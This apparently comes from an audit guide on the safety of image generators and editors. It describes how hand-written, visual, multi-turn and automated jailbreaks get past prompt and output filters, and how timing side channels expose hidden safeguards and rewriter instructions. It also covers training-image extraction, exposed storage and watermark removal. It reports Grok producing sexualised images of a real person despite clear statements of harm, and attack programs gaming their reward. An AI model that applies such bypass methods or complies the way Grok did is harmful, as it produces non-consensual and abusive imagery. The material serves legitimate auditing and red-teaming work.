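A hand-written attack is a request that a person words so that the safeguards accept it but the image model still produces the prohibited picture. Such attacks are possible because prompt filters and image models learn from different material. A prompt filter learns from text that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, while an image model learns from captioned pictures, and people caption similar pictures in many different ways. The image model can therefore draw a prohibited scene from wording that nobody has labelled.

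Indirect description avoids the forbidden words by describing what the picture should look like. It mainly tests the prompt filter. A blocklist almost inevitably misses it, because it checks for particular words and not for what the picture would show. Even a language model that assesses the whole request has to work that out from the description. Attackers can also disguise the forbidden words or write in a little-used language that the filter handles badly.

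Another form of indirect description hides the prohibited detail in a long passage about clothes, lighting and setting. This tests filters that give the whole request a single score. The innocent details can lower the score below the threshold, but the image model still works from the full description, including the prohibited detail.

Artistic or educational framing, such as asking for a painting or a medical diagram, tests how context affects a safeguard's decisions. Companies want to serve art students and nurses, so they have good reason to make their filters more lenient with such requests. But the stated purpose mostly affects the picture's style, and the result may be just as explicit as a picture requested without it. A stricter filter would stop more attacks but also block more legitimate requests, so auditors should send genuine artistic and medical requests alongside the hostile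 ones.

A request can also give an innocent explanation for something threatening, such as a weapon. The prompt filter receives the explanation, but a still picture usually can't show it, so the viewer sees only the threat. An output filter that looks for forbidden objects one at a time may miss the threat too, because the harm comes from how the objects and people relate to each other.

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* measured five classes of attack, all written in ordinary language. Its headline result is a success rate of up to 74.47 per cent on Stable Diffusion, an older open-weight model rather than a commercial service. (The paper gives the version as 1.4 in its text and 1.5 in its results.) This rate is for the most successful class, which replaced prohibited terms with harmless descriptive ones, and was measured with one of three automatic checkers.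 The study counted a prompt as successful if at least one of four images got past the safeguards and showed restricted content. With one image per prompt, the rate on the same checker was 54.95 per cent.

The study also tested the five classes on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, with 150 attempts per class on each system. The lowest success rate was 49.33 per cent and the highest was 74.00 per cent, both on Sora. The class that did best on Stable Diffusion also did best on all four of the other systems, which suggests that they share a weakness.

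The exact percentages are less reliable. Four of the twenty published rates can't come from 150 attempts. For example, 62.33 per cent of 150 is about 93.5, and the count must be a whole number. All twenty rates are possible with a total of 300, so the researchers may have counted two images or two judgments per attempt. They judged the images with existing safety checkers and by eye, and a company applying its own rule might have judged some of them differently. It might, for example, allow a nude in the style of a classical painting.

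The paper also gives no success rate for plain requests on the commercial systems. It says they are typically blocked, which makes the attacks look effective, but without a count nobody can tell how much the rewording raised the success rate. This matters most for Grok, which was carrying out plain requests to sexualise photographs only three months before the paper appeared.

### Instructions inside a picture

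Many photo editors now accept instructions drawn on the photograph. A user can circle a lamp, write "remove this" beside it, and leave the text box empty. This is convenient for ordinary editing, but a prompt filter that checks only typed text misses these instructions.

In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) built IESBench, a benchmark of 1,054 images, each marked with a harmful editing instruction. The images cover 15 categories of harm, including evidence tampering and copyright tampering. The researchers sent them without typed text. They counted an attack as successful if it got past the safeguards, and separately had Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each edit was usable and rate its harmfulness from 1 to 5.

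| System | Got past the safeguards | Usable edit rated 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 52.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, online version | 97.5% | 73.8% |

The paper's summary gives 80.9 per cent as its top result, but that is Nano Banana Pro's figure, and two other commercial systems did worse. The right-hand column is closer to what auditors count as a violation, because a blurred or meaningless edit can get past the safeguards and harm nobody. By that measure, GPT Image 1.5 failed on about 550 of the 1,054 images. Gemini's ratings seem reasonable on average. In a 5 per cent sample of edits from all the models, it rated 75.0 per cent as usable and highly harmful, compared with 75.1 per cent for human judges.

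An average over 15 kinds of harm is a poor guide to how well a model enforces any one rule. Requests for copyright tampering got past GPT Image 1.5's safeguards 95.7 per cent of the time and Nano Banana Pro's 41.3 per cent, even though GPT Image 1.5 had the lower rate overall. An auditor interested in sexual images would need separate results for that category.

Hou and colleagues also sent a fifth of the benchmark's harmful requests as typed text, a baseline that the low-effort study lacks. Typed requests got past GPT Image 1.5's safeguards 46.8 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent for the same requests drawn in a picture. For Nano Banana Pro, the rate rose from 48.8 to 84.4 per cent. Seedream let through more than 93 per cent of requests in either form.

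The researchers attribute the gap to safety training that focuses on language, and tests of their proposed defence give this some support. The defence makes the model reason in words about whether the result would be safe before it edits an image. In a test that mixed harmful and harmless images, the model caught about three-quarters of the attacks with this step and about half without it, which is close to what guessing would achieve. The model could evidently extract the instruction from the picture, but it had to put the request into words before its safety training had much effect.

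The defence only reduced the attack success rate on a local copy of Qwen's editor from 100 to 66.9 per cent. Better models may make the problem worse. Some of the weaker editors in the study produced useless edits because they could not interpret the drawn instructions, and this accidental protection will disappear as editors improve.

### Requests built up over several turns

A multi-turn attack uses chat memory to reach a prohibited picture through a series of small changes. A prompt filter that checks one message at a time misses their combined effect, because only the image model works from the current picture or the conversation so far.

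*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks* describes two earlier methods of this type. Chain-of-Jailbreak steers a model towards restricted content in stages. ColJailBreak adds the prohibited content piece by piece through inpainting, which redraws a selected part of an image. Both test whether the system checks the accumulated result as well as the latest change. An output filter is well suited to this check because it can compare the whole picture with the rule after every turn.

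Conversations can also test whether a system becomes more careful as it is given more evidence of harm. After Grok had generated a picture of a reporter's colleague in a bikini, the reporter told it that the man had been abused as a child and asked for a more humiliating pose. Grok complied, and it kept producing sexualised pictures after the reporter described the man as crying. Clear, repeated and increasingly serious statements of harm were not enough to make Grok stop, though the exchange did not bypass a safeguard, since the first request had already worked.

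Auditors have to decide whether to count failures in such conversations per conversation or per request. If one conversation in ten produces a violation and each contains ten requests, the failure rate is 10 per cent per conversation but may be only 1 per cent per request. The rate per conversation better shows what a persistent user can get.

### Human testers and fixed lists

An auditor can send a fixed list of requests or let people improvise, and the two approaches find different things. The Reuters reporters sent only 98 requests, but they could react to each answer. They tried different stories about consent and noticed when Grok had drawn the wrong person. IESBench tests much more broadly, covering 15 categories and giving every system the same images. But it tests only what its makers thought of, and because each test is a single marked picture, it can't find weaknesses that appear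 only later in a conversation.

Improvising is easy to start, but every further request takes a person's time. With a list, somebody has to write, check and label each item first, but a script can then send them all overnight. Judging the results takes more work. IESBench's main test covered seven models with 7,378 requests in total, so a person who spent one minute on each result would need about 123 hours. Hou and colleagues call manual judging prohibitively expensive and hard to standardise, partly because different people are sensitive to different images, so they used a model as the judge.

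Fixed lists are much easier to repeat. Reuters used 55 requests in its first round and 43 in its second, so a different mix of requests may account for some of the fall in Grok's compliance. Sending the same list twice would have ruled this out. In August 2026, after its report, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether an app on Hugging Face can produce intimate images of people without their consent. A tool like this can recheck apps whenever their developers change them, which would be tedious to do by hand.

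A published list becomes less useful over time because developers can train a model to refuse the exact items on it, which improves the score more than the system's safety. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping part of the list private and adding new items that human testers discover.

In the Larkfield audit, for example, a free tester might find that Tidy follows an instruction written on a photograph after refusing the same instruction in the text box. One success could be luck, so the auditors could write 20 instructions of the same kind and send each one three times in each form, using 120 requests from the free-testing allowance. If the instructions written on photographs worked 30 times out of 60 and the typed ones worked 3 times, Larkfield would know that it needs a safeguard that reads instructions in uploaded photographs.

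## Automated search for failures

An automated search uses a program to send a request, check the result and change the next request accordingly, as the Reuters reporters did by hand. The program can do this thousands of times, so it can find failures that are too rare or odd for a person to come across. But it usually relies on another program to judge the images, and if that program misjudges one, the whole search can go in the wrong direction.

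### The search loop

In an automated search, a program writes a request, the system under test responds, a judge scores the response, and the program uses the score to write its next request.

Suppose an auditor is testing the rule against images of named politicians. The system blocks the first request, which scores 0. A reworded request gets through but produces an anonymous man in a suit, which scores 0.2. The program keeps the wording that got past the filter and varies the rest. It stops when a picture scores above a chosen threshold, such as 0.7, or when it runs out of target calls (requests to the system under test).

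*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of automated search. One model writes the requests, and a second scores both the request and the picture and explains its scores. The first model receives the most successful requests so far and a comparison of the last two attempts. Neither model is retrained during the search, so all the improvement comes from the growing record of attempts.

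Before starting, the auditor has to supply a rule precise enough for a program to apply, a judge with a threshold for success, and a limit on the number of calls to the target model. The program also needs starting material, such as a few sample requests or short scene descriptions. The auditor also needs a language model that will write hostile requests, which many commercial models refuse to do.

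The program can work without any information about how the safeguards work. Like a human attacker, it can use requests that the filters accept but that lead the image model to draw prohibited content, and it can resend the same request in case a later attempt succeeds.

The search improves faster when the system reveals more about each attempt. If a service returns nothing when it blocks a request, the program can't distinguish an attempt that almost worked from one that was far off. A company testing its own product can also score the blocked images, so it can search more efficiently than an outside attacker. Auditors who receive the company's logs gain part of this advantage.

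### From swapping words to training an attacker

*SneakyPrompt* (2023) is an early example of the loop. Its program replaces the words most likely to trigger a filter and learns from the results which replacements to try next. The program receives a small penalty if the system blocks a request. If the system returns a picture, the program receives a reward based on how closely the picture matches the original, prohibited request. Without this comparison, the program could succeed by writing harmless requests.

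To demonstrate the method without explicit images, the researchers built a filter that blocked pictures of cats and dogs. The search got past this filter for about 99 per cent of requests, with an average of 17 calls to the target per request. It always got past Stable Diffusion's own filter, with about 10 calls per request. Choosing replacements at random also worked every time but took about 1,094 calls.

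OpenAI's DALL·E 2 was harder to bypass. The search got past its safeguards for 57.15 per cent of requests, using about 24 calls on average. Hand-written prompts from two earlier papers never got past them. That comparison favours the program, because a human tester would revise a prompt after a refusal, whereas these prompts were fixed.

These figures count requests that got past a filter, which is a looser standard than violations confirmed by people. Some successes were also hard to repeat. When the researchers reused prompts that had got past Stable Diffusion's filter, only 69.35 per cent worked again, because the model generated a different image each time. On DALL·E 2, all the reused prompts worked again.

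The researchers alerted OpenAI, and by November 2023 the prompts no longer produced such images on DALL·E 2, according to MIT Technology Review's *Text-to-image AI models can be tricked into generating disturbing images* (2023). OpenAI had therefore dealt with those prompts, but only a new search could have shown whether it had fixed the underlying weakness.

Searching separately for each prompt is slow and often produces gibberish that a filter can recognise as unnatural text. In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to add readable endings to harmless requests. The trained model wrote attacks nearly a thousand times faster than the earlier methods they tested. On an image model altered to stop it generating nudity, it succeeded with 30.5 per cent of prompts, compared with 9.5 per cent for the best earlier method. On another altered model, it did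 slightly worse than the best earlier method.

*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write requests that both get past the filters and produce harmful images. Some earlier programs found requests that produced very harmful images but were easy to block, while others found requests that got past the filters but produced nothing harmful.

The researchers trained a small open model on examples of hostile requests, including some that had already worked on Stable Diffusion. They then trained it further against a copy of Stable Diffusion fitted with three filters. The model received one reward for harmful images and a second, based on the same harm score, only if the request and the image passed every filter. A harmless image therefore earned little reward even if it passed them all. Further rewards encouraged variety and discouraged words on a blocklist.

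This training requires a score for every image, including those the filters block. Commercial services don't return blocked images, so Wang and colleagues trained on systems they controlled and then tried the resulting prompts on three services. They sent each service 100 prompts for nudity, with one image per prompt.

| Service | Returned an image | Returned an image judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
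| Leonardo.Ai | 80% | 70% |
| fal.ai | 42% | 30% |
| Stability AI | 95% | 47% |

Stability AI's service returned an image for almost every prompt, but about half of those images fell below the threshold for harm. Prompts from ART, an earlier method in the same test, produced an image on fal.ai 97 per cent of the time but a harmful one only 3 per cent of the time.

GenBreak's results are impressive because the program was never trained against these services and had only one attempt per prompt. But they depend on an automated judge that averages three detectors, and one of these, NudeNet, missed most violations when other researchers later checked it. Each rate also has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points because it comes from only 100 prompts.

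Training a language model for each target takes a lot of computation, and some newer methods are designed to avoid this. *JANUS* (2026) adjusts only the mix between two sources of prompts. On a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, its success rate was 43.15 per cent, compared with 25.30 per cent for earlier methods.

### Searching for strategies

In September 2026, researchers at White Circle, a company that sells AI security, published *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a search aimed at better-defended commercial systems. The search looks for general strategies instead of individual prompts. For the rule about politicians, a strategy would be a set of written instructions for requesting a picture of any politician in any setting, while a prompt would request a single picture of the prime minister.

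A language model applies each strategy to several short scene descriptions, producing many different prompts. This tests the strategy more fairly than a single prompt would, because a good strategy can fail through one unlucky choice of words. The program sends each prompt three times and keeps the highest score.

The search has two stages. In the first, 16 groups of strategies develop separately. The program picks a promising strategy from a group, rewrites it using recent results and tests the new version. It occasionally copies a strategy from one group to another, which spreads useful ideas without making all the groups alike. This stage is limited to 2,500 target calls.

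The program ranks each strategy by the average score of its three best prompts. Most prompts fail against a well-guarded system, so averaging all the scores would hide the rare successes. In a smaller experiment on a local system, ranking by the best five prompts gave a success rate of 2.87 per cent, compared with 0.92 per cent when ranking by all prompts.

In the second stage, the program stops rewriting and uses another 1,500 calls to test the five best strategies. It gives more calls to those that keep succeeding but occasionally tries the others. The table shows the results for female nudity, the category the researchers used for their main comparisons. A prompt counts as successful if at least one of its three images is a violation.

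| System | First stage, confirmed by people | Second stage, according to the automated judge | Second stage, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI), standard moderation | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |

The second-stage rates come from strategies that the program had already selected for success, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary user, or even a casual attacker, would succeed. They also count prompts rather than images, so a rate of 13.33 per cent could mean that as few as 4.4 per cent of images were confirmed violations. The second stage covered about 500 prompts per system, so the GPT-Image-2 result is based on about 16 successful prompts.

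White Circle has a commercial interest in showing that current safeguards fail, and members of the research team confirmed the violations themselves. But they counted only explicit violations, not borderline images, which lowered their headline figures. The highest of these is for a product that OpenAI had retired before the paper appeared.

RISE also found violations in four other categories. On GPT-Image-2, the estimated success rates were 31.0 per cent for hateful images, 19.1 per cent for graphic violence, 11.2 per cent for self-injury and 7.4 per cent for suicide. These estimates are less certain than the nudity results because people checked only a sample of the images and disagreed more about what counted as a violation. Still, an auditor who tested only for nudity would greatly overestimate the system's other safeguards.

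The researchers normally wrote prompts with a public version of the Qwen model that had been modified to remove its tendency to refuse. For two categories on DALL·E 3, this model found too few violations, so they switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to write the prompts, and the researchers had to get around its safeguards before they could use it.

### Why searches break down

A program that learns from its successes needs some to start with. Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt an earlier method of this kind and ran it on a local image generator with an adjustable filter. On a lenient setting, 1,444 calls to the generator produced 51 images that the automated judge counted as violations. On a strict setting, 1,550 calls produced three, which were too few to train on. A program trained first on the lenient setting had no success on the strict one.

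A search may fail only because the program never found a first success to learn from. Scores for partial success can help, because the program can then learn from near misses. The RISE team wrote its scoring rules with this in mind.

Many searches start from prompts that people have written, but the program may then add little of its own. RPG-RT, an earlier method that the RISE team examined, started from 33 such prompts and mostly repeated or recombined parts of them. When the team substituted simpler starting prompts, RPG-RT found no violations. Its original success rate mainly reflected the quality of the human-written prompts, and a developer could greatly reduce it by blocking them.

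RISE also depends on people more than its paper suggests. The researchers wrote a short starting strategy and general advice on what kinds of approach to explore, but the paper lists only the scoring rules and a few scene descriptions as human input. In a test on the local system, replacing the strategy with a bare instruction and removing the advice cut the success rate from 3.67 to 0.3 per cent.

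The program can also learn to exploit errors in its judge. If the judge misclassifies certain harmless pictures as nudity, the search will produce more and more of them, because they earn the same reward as real nudity. With a weak judge, RPG-RT appeared to succeed on 17 of 33 prompts. A better judge found three violations among the 990 images requested.

Other rewards can fail in the same way. After long training, GenBreak's language model began to fill its requests with odd punctuation, which earned the reward for variety. A separate program meant to detect gibberish did not flag these requests, so Wang and colleagues added fixed rules on punctuation.

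One precaution is to use different judges to guide the search and to count the results. Ma and colleagues separate these roles, but one of the three models they use for counting also guides the search. Human reviewers provide a more independent check. On DALL·E 3, they confirmed only a little over half of the prompts that RISE's automated judge had counted as successful in the second stage.

### Costs, and when to use people instead

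The three main methods spend their budgets differently.

| Method | Preparation | Calls to the system under test |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Little, as each search starts afresh | About 24 per request on DALL·E 2 |
| GenBreak | About 62 hours on one high-end graphics processor, most of it repeated for each image model and type of harm | One per finished prompt |
| RISE | No training, but four high-end processors to run the prompt writer | 4,000 per system and type of harm |

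GenBreak suits an auditor who wants to test many services, because the same prompts can be sent to all of them. RISE searches each system directly, so it can adapt to that system's safeguards but makes far more calls to it. Over both stages, RISE needed roughly 35 calls for each confirmed successful prompt on DALL·E 3, 40 on Nano Banana 2 and 140 on GPT-Image-2. If an image cost five cents, the images for a full search would cost $200, and the processors, the automated judge and the people who check the results would add to that.

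Programs are the better choice when failures are rare, the rule is easy to judge from the picture, and the auditor can make thousands of calls. They also try wordings that would not occur to a person, and they can repeat the search after a repair, though the second run will not try exactly the same wordings.

People are better than automated tools at applying rules that depend on context. In the RISE study, for example, it was sometimes unclear whether a red liquid was meant to be blood. People can also try uploaded photographs and long conversations, while SneakyPrompt, GenBreak and RISE search only for single typed requests.

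None of the three studies gave programs and human testers the same budget on the same system, so it remains unclear how much better programs are than skilled people. The hand-written attacks in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks* succeeded much more often than RISE did for nudity. But that study used different systems, a broader range of prohibited content and a different way of judging success, so the gap doesn't show that people are better.

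The two approaches also work well together. A human tester can find a new kind of weakness, and a program can then explore hundreds of variations on it. The Larkfield audit excludes attackers who use automated tools. To include them, the auditors could turn the free testers' discoveries into starting strategies and run a search the size of RISE's. That would take 4,000 requests, nearly twice the main test's 2,160, and the auditors would first have to adapt the method to uploaded photographs.

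## Testing for leaks of safeguards, training images and personal files

Leaks need separate tests, many of which don't depend on what the pictures show. Even if the Larkfield auditors found no violations in their main test of 2,160 requests, Tidy could still be storing customers' photographs where anyone can open them, or copying pictures of real people from its training data. An audit of prohibited images would probably miss both problems, because an ordinary holiday photograph breaks no rule about nudity, whoever it belongs to.

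### Working out hidden safeguards from response times

Villa and colleagues reconstructed the safeguards of OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 partly by timing refusals. A blocklist can refuse a request almost instantly, but an output filter can't act until the system has made a picture. The delay before a refusal is a clue to which safeguard caused it. Security researchers call this kind of indirect evidence a side channel.

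For DALL·E 2, the researchers chose 25 words that the system always refused, including the names of political leaders, and made a slightly altered version of each. They alternated between the two versions so that changes in server load would affect both. The system refused all the original words within 0.25 seconds but took longer to refuse the altered ones. The altered words apparently got past a blocklist and reached a slower filter. That filter may have compared the request's embedding with forbidden ideas, but the researchers could not confirm this.

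DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. The prompt rewriter probably ran before any filter, because responses to identical prompts varied, as a rewriter's output does, but a slow first filter could also explain the delay. Most refusals arrived within five seconds, but a small cluster came at about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than most finished pictures. In those cases the system had probably made a picture and then withheld it.

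The researchers also compared which of 84 hostile prompts the two systems refused. DALL·E 2 rejected eight that DALL·E 3 accepted, and DALL·E 3 rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted. The filters could still have been identical, since DALL·E 3's rewriter might have cleaned up some prompts before the filter checked them. To test this, the researchers took 100 of the most toxic rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and sent them to DALL·E 2. It rejected 23, so OpenAI had evidently not just reused the old filters.

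Because ChatGPT leaked rewritten prompts to users' browsers, the researchers could time the rewriting and the drawing separately. Across 362 requests, a 4.8-second cutoff separated the two stages with only five errors. The researchers then collected 40 error messages. Those that mentioned the content policy tended to come early, as one would expect from a text filter. Another message referred to unspecified "issues" and always came after the cutoff, so it probably concealed an output filter. Timing might also have helped Reuters' reporters, who could not tell whether Grok's generic errors were refusals or faults.

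ChatGPT and the API also revealed the rewriter's hidden instructions when the researchers asked for them. The two sets differed slightly. Only the API's set included a rule to vary the descent and gender of the people in pictures. A language model can invent instructions like these, so the paper suggests asking several times and checking whether the system's behavior matches the instructions.

Villa and colleagues did not see the filters directly. Their measurements support the order they propose for the safeguards, but their account of how each safeguard works also draws on earlier research and OpenAI's documents.

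### Little-used languages and possible repairs

For their largest test, the researchers took 42 hostile prompts from earlier studies, put them into 27 languages and introduced each in three ways, making 3,402 prompts. DALL·E 3 accepted a larger share of the prompts in some little-used languages than in English. Yiddish prompts produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful images as English ones, and Maori prompts more than 1.4 times as many.

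The rewriter may explain much of this. When DALL·E 3 accepted an English prompt, the rewriter usually softened it, cutting its toxicity score by a median of 84 per cent. The safety training behind this softening seems to work less well in languages with little text online. The web archive the researchers used to gauge how much text each language has online contained about 1.3 billion pages in English and 46,000 in Yiddish.

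The exact ratios are uncertain because an automatic classifier counted the harmful images and found no more than about 20 in any language, so a few mistakes could change the ratios noticeably. With 26 languages compared with English, a few would also look unusually bad by chance. Still, the results support the Larkfield audit's choice of Urdu, which the study classes as a language with few digital resources.

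The study also found that the rewriter handled negation correctly but the image model's text encoder largely ignored it, so the two could interpret the same sentence in opposite ways.

Villa and colleagues propose six countermeasures. The first is to send the user's browser only the data the interface needs. The second is to delete each rewritten prompt from the chat model's working text after use, so that users cannot extract it. The third is to delay each refusal until it takes as long as a successful request usually does, which would hide how quickly the system refused. A purely random delay would not be enough, because an attacker could find the pattern by repeating a request. The fourth is to keep a temporary list of rejected requests and refuse repeats immediately, which would make repeated measurements less useful. The last two are to translate requests in little-used languages before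 checking them and to use the same filters on all of a company's models.

If refusals took as long as successful requests, people whose harmless requests were refused would wait longer. But an automated search could no longer use refusal times to identify which requests had got past more safeguards.

Nobody can now repeat the study on the original services. OpenAI removed both models from its API on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and its *ChatGPT release notes* set 30 August as the retirement date for the official DALL·E tool inside ChatGPT. Auditors can use the same methods on newer generators, but they will have to measure the response times again.

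### Stable Diffusion's unpublished list

An earlier study showed that secrecy can also hide how little a safeguard covers. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, anyone could read the code of its output filter. The filter used CLIP to compare each picture with 17 forbidden concepts and blacked out any that came too close to one. But the developers had published the concepts only as numbers, without the words they stood for.

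Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the words much as one might recover a weak password, by running a long list of likely words through CLIP and looking for matching numbers. This identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 were sexual. The filter became stricter about sexual content when a picture resembled a child, but it ignored violence and gore, even in pictures of children.

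The filter also blocked harmless pictures. It rejected 8 of 15 attempts to show Donald Trump jumping into a swimming pool, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden or several other people. After the study came out, they learned that a little-known online repository contained a plain list of concepts, which confirmed that their method had worked.

The developers said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accepted this aim as reasonable but thought the drawbacks of secrecy were too great, because people who built apps on Stable Diffusion could not know that they needed a separate filter for violence. They cited the old computer security principle that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret.

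A company can publish the categories its filters cover, which app developers need to know, and still follow the advice to hide response times and rewritten prompts. Publishing the categories doesn't reveal which safeguard stopped a particular request.

### Recovering training images

Image models can memorise some of their training images closely enough to reproduce them. This can infringe copyright and expose any private photographs in the training data. Auditors test for it by trying to make the model produce a near-copy of a training image, a technique researchers call extraction.

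The best-known test appears in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which later papers usually cite as "Carlini et al.". It covered diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing random noise. The researchers started with the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, because models are more likely to memorise repeated images. They used each image's caption as a prompt to generate 500 pictures, or 175 million in total.

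Each picture starts from different random noise, so the 500 should normally look different. If at least ten were nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised an image, and they compared the result with the training data. They counted it as a copy if the typical difference between corresponding pixels was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Saving a picture as a fairly low-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.)

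This method found 94 copies. The researchers also checked the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye and reported a total of 109, though they mention finding only 13 more, which would make 107. In 58 per cent of the copies, the main subject was a recognisable person.

The researchers also tested Imagen, a Google model that was not public, and tried to extract unusual images as well as heavily duplicated ones.

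| Model | Images they tried to extract | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 with the most duplicates | 94 |
| Imagen | 1,000 with the most duplicates | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

The paper concludes that Imagen memorised more than Stable Diffusion. The results for duplicated images are weak evidence for this, because the Imagen test used only the 1,000 most duplicated images, which are the easiest to extract. The results for unusual images are more convincing, though Imagen copied only three. These results also matter more for privacy, because each of the three images appeared only once in Imagen's training data, as a private person's photograph probably would.

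The definition of a copy is deliberately strict. A new, recognisable picture of Barack Obama didn't count because it matched no particular training image. A model can therefore pass an extraction test and still produce convincing pictures of real people.

A related test, membership inference, checks whether a particular picture was in the training data. This could help a photographer who suspects that a company used their work. Nasr and colleagues, using access to the internals of small models trained for the experiment, identified 71 per cent of the training images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. The test worked better on models that produced better pictures, so improving quality may weaken privacy somewhat.

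### Extraction from newer models

Removing duplicates from the training data can reduce memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4 with far less computation than an earlier attack. Some newer systems copied most of a training picture but changed part of it, even after their developers had removed duplicates. For example, a shop's photograph of a cushion might reappear with a different pattern on the fabric. Comparing whole pictures can miss such a copy, so the auditor has to find the original and ignore the part that changes.

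*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced the whole of a picture that an older version had memorised, but still drew recognisable elements of it, such as a person in a particular pose. The researchers could trace these elements to their source because they had already studied the older version. An auditor who started with version 3.5 could easily have concluded that it had memorised nothing.

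Some newer generators are autoregressive, meaning they build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) recovered up to 698 training images from such models with 5,000 generations. That is far more efficient than the attack on Stable Diffusion, but the researchers gave the model part of each training image and had it complete the rest. An attacker would already need part of a photograph, so the result is better evidence that the models memorise images than that a stranger could discover private pictures.

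Models that individuals retrain and share may be a greater privacy risk, because they often learn from a small personal collection of images. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) studies an attacker who downloads both the original model and the retrained one. The attacker may also get the training captions, since some people publish them with the model. Auditors of model-sharing sites should therefore check whose pictures were used to retrain the models, as well as what the models can draw.

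Outside auditors find extraction hard to test on commercial generators. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods rely on help such as captions, access to the training data or several specially trained models. An outsider might notice that a prompt keeps producing the same picture, but can't prove it is a copy without finding the original. A search of the public web may find it, but not if it was never online.

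Developers can run a more reliable test by planting "canaries", invented images added to the training data to see whether anyone can extract them. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists canaries among the defences against extraction, along with removing duplicates and differentially private training, which limits how much any single image can influence the model. However, Nasr and colleagues found that existing privacy techniques made the model too much less useful.

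### Files that anyone can open

The largest leaks of personal pictures have required no knowledge of AI. In April 2025, Bîzgă reported in *Thousands Of AI-Generated and Deepfake Images Exposed in Unprotected Database Online* that the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler had found a database of 93,485 files with no password. It apparently belonged to GenNomis, a South Korean image service. The files included sexual face-swaps, illegal images depicting minors, and users' prompts.

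Later that year, Fowler found a larger database that had no password or encryption. It contained 1,099,985 images and videos from another AI image generator (Fowler, 2025, *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images*). Nearly all the files in a small sample were pornographic. Leaks like these can harm people who have never used the service, because someone else may have uploaded their photographs.

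In 2026, the news site Cybernews found that an Android app called Video AI Art Generator & Maker had left its cloud storage open. Rudgers (2026), in *When Apps Expose User Data*, reports that the leak exposed more than eight million files, including nearly two million private images and videos, and attributes it to a basic configuration error. PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026) reported that the developers secured the storage soon after Cybernews contacted them. Another app associated with the same company had exposed 300 million messages from 25 million users through a separate error, according to TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor*. An auditor who finds one such mistake should therefore check the company's other products.

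Protecting storage with a password doesn't help if the app reveals the password. The security company Trend Micro examined an AI program for repairing photographs and videos and found the keys to its cloud storage inside the program. The storage held sensitive customer data, AI models and copies of the company's software. Anyone with the keys could change files as well as read them, so an attacker might have been able to replace a model or program that customers would later download.

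Auditors can look for these problems without viewing customers' files. They can create two test accounts, upload harmless pictures to one, and try to open them from the other or without logging in. They can also delete a picture and check whether its old web address still works. Testing with the company's permission is much safer legally, since opening a stranger's private files may be a crime even if no password protects them. Exposed files may also include illegal images, as in the GenNomis case, so it is better to prove the fault with the test pictures and open nothing else.

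This test is needed even when a company assures users that their files are safe. The people-search service ClarityCheck told users that their image searches were "private and secure", but it had left more than nine million image files open to the public, according to Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026). ClarityCheck doesn't generate images, but photo editors that store uploads can make the same mistake.

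### Whether provenance marks survive editing

A provenance mark identifies an image's source, such as the generator that made it. Some companies attach a signed record to the image file, often using an industry standard called C2PA. Others, including Google with SynthID, put an invisible watermark in the pixels. A missing or broken mark doesn't make an image prohibited, so an audit that looks only for prohibited images would miss this failure too.

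A screenshot copies the visible picture but not the signed record, and many websites remove such records when people upload images. A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot, but heavy cropping, compression or redrawing may damage it.

Auditors can test whether a mark survives ordinary editing by generating a few hundred harmless images, saving several altered copies of each, and running the company's detector on all of them. The alterations should include common ones, such as resizing the image or sending it through a messaging app. Auditors should report the result for each alteration separately, because an average would tell users very little. For example, a mark that always survives resizing but never survives screenshots would average 50 per cent across the two.

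Auditors need to test deliberate watermark removal separately, because an attacker can choose changes that damage the watermark but barely change how the picture looks. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) developed an attack that works without knowledge of the watermark's design or access to its detector. After the attack, even the most durable watermark they tested was detectable in only 43 per cent of images. Failure to detect a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a photograph is real.

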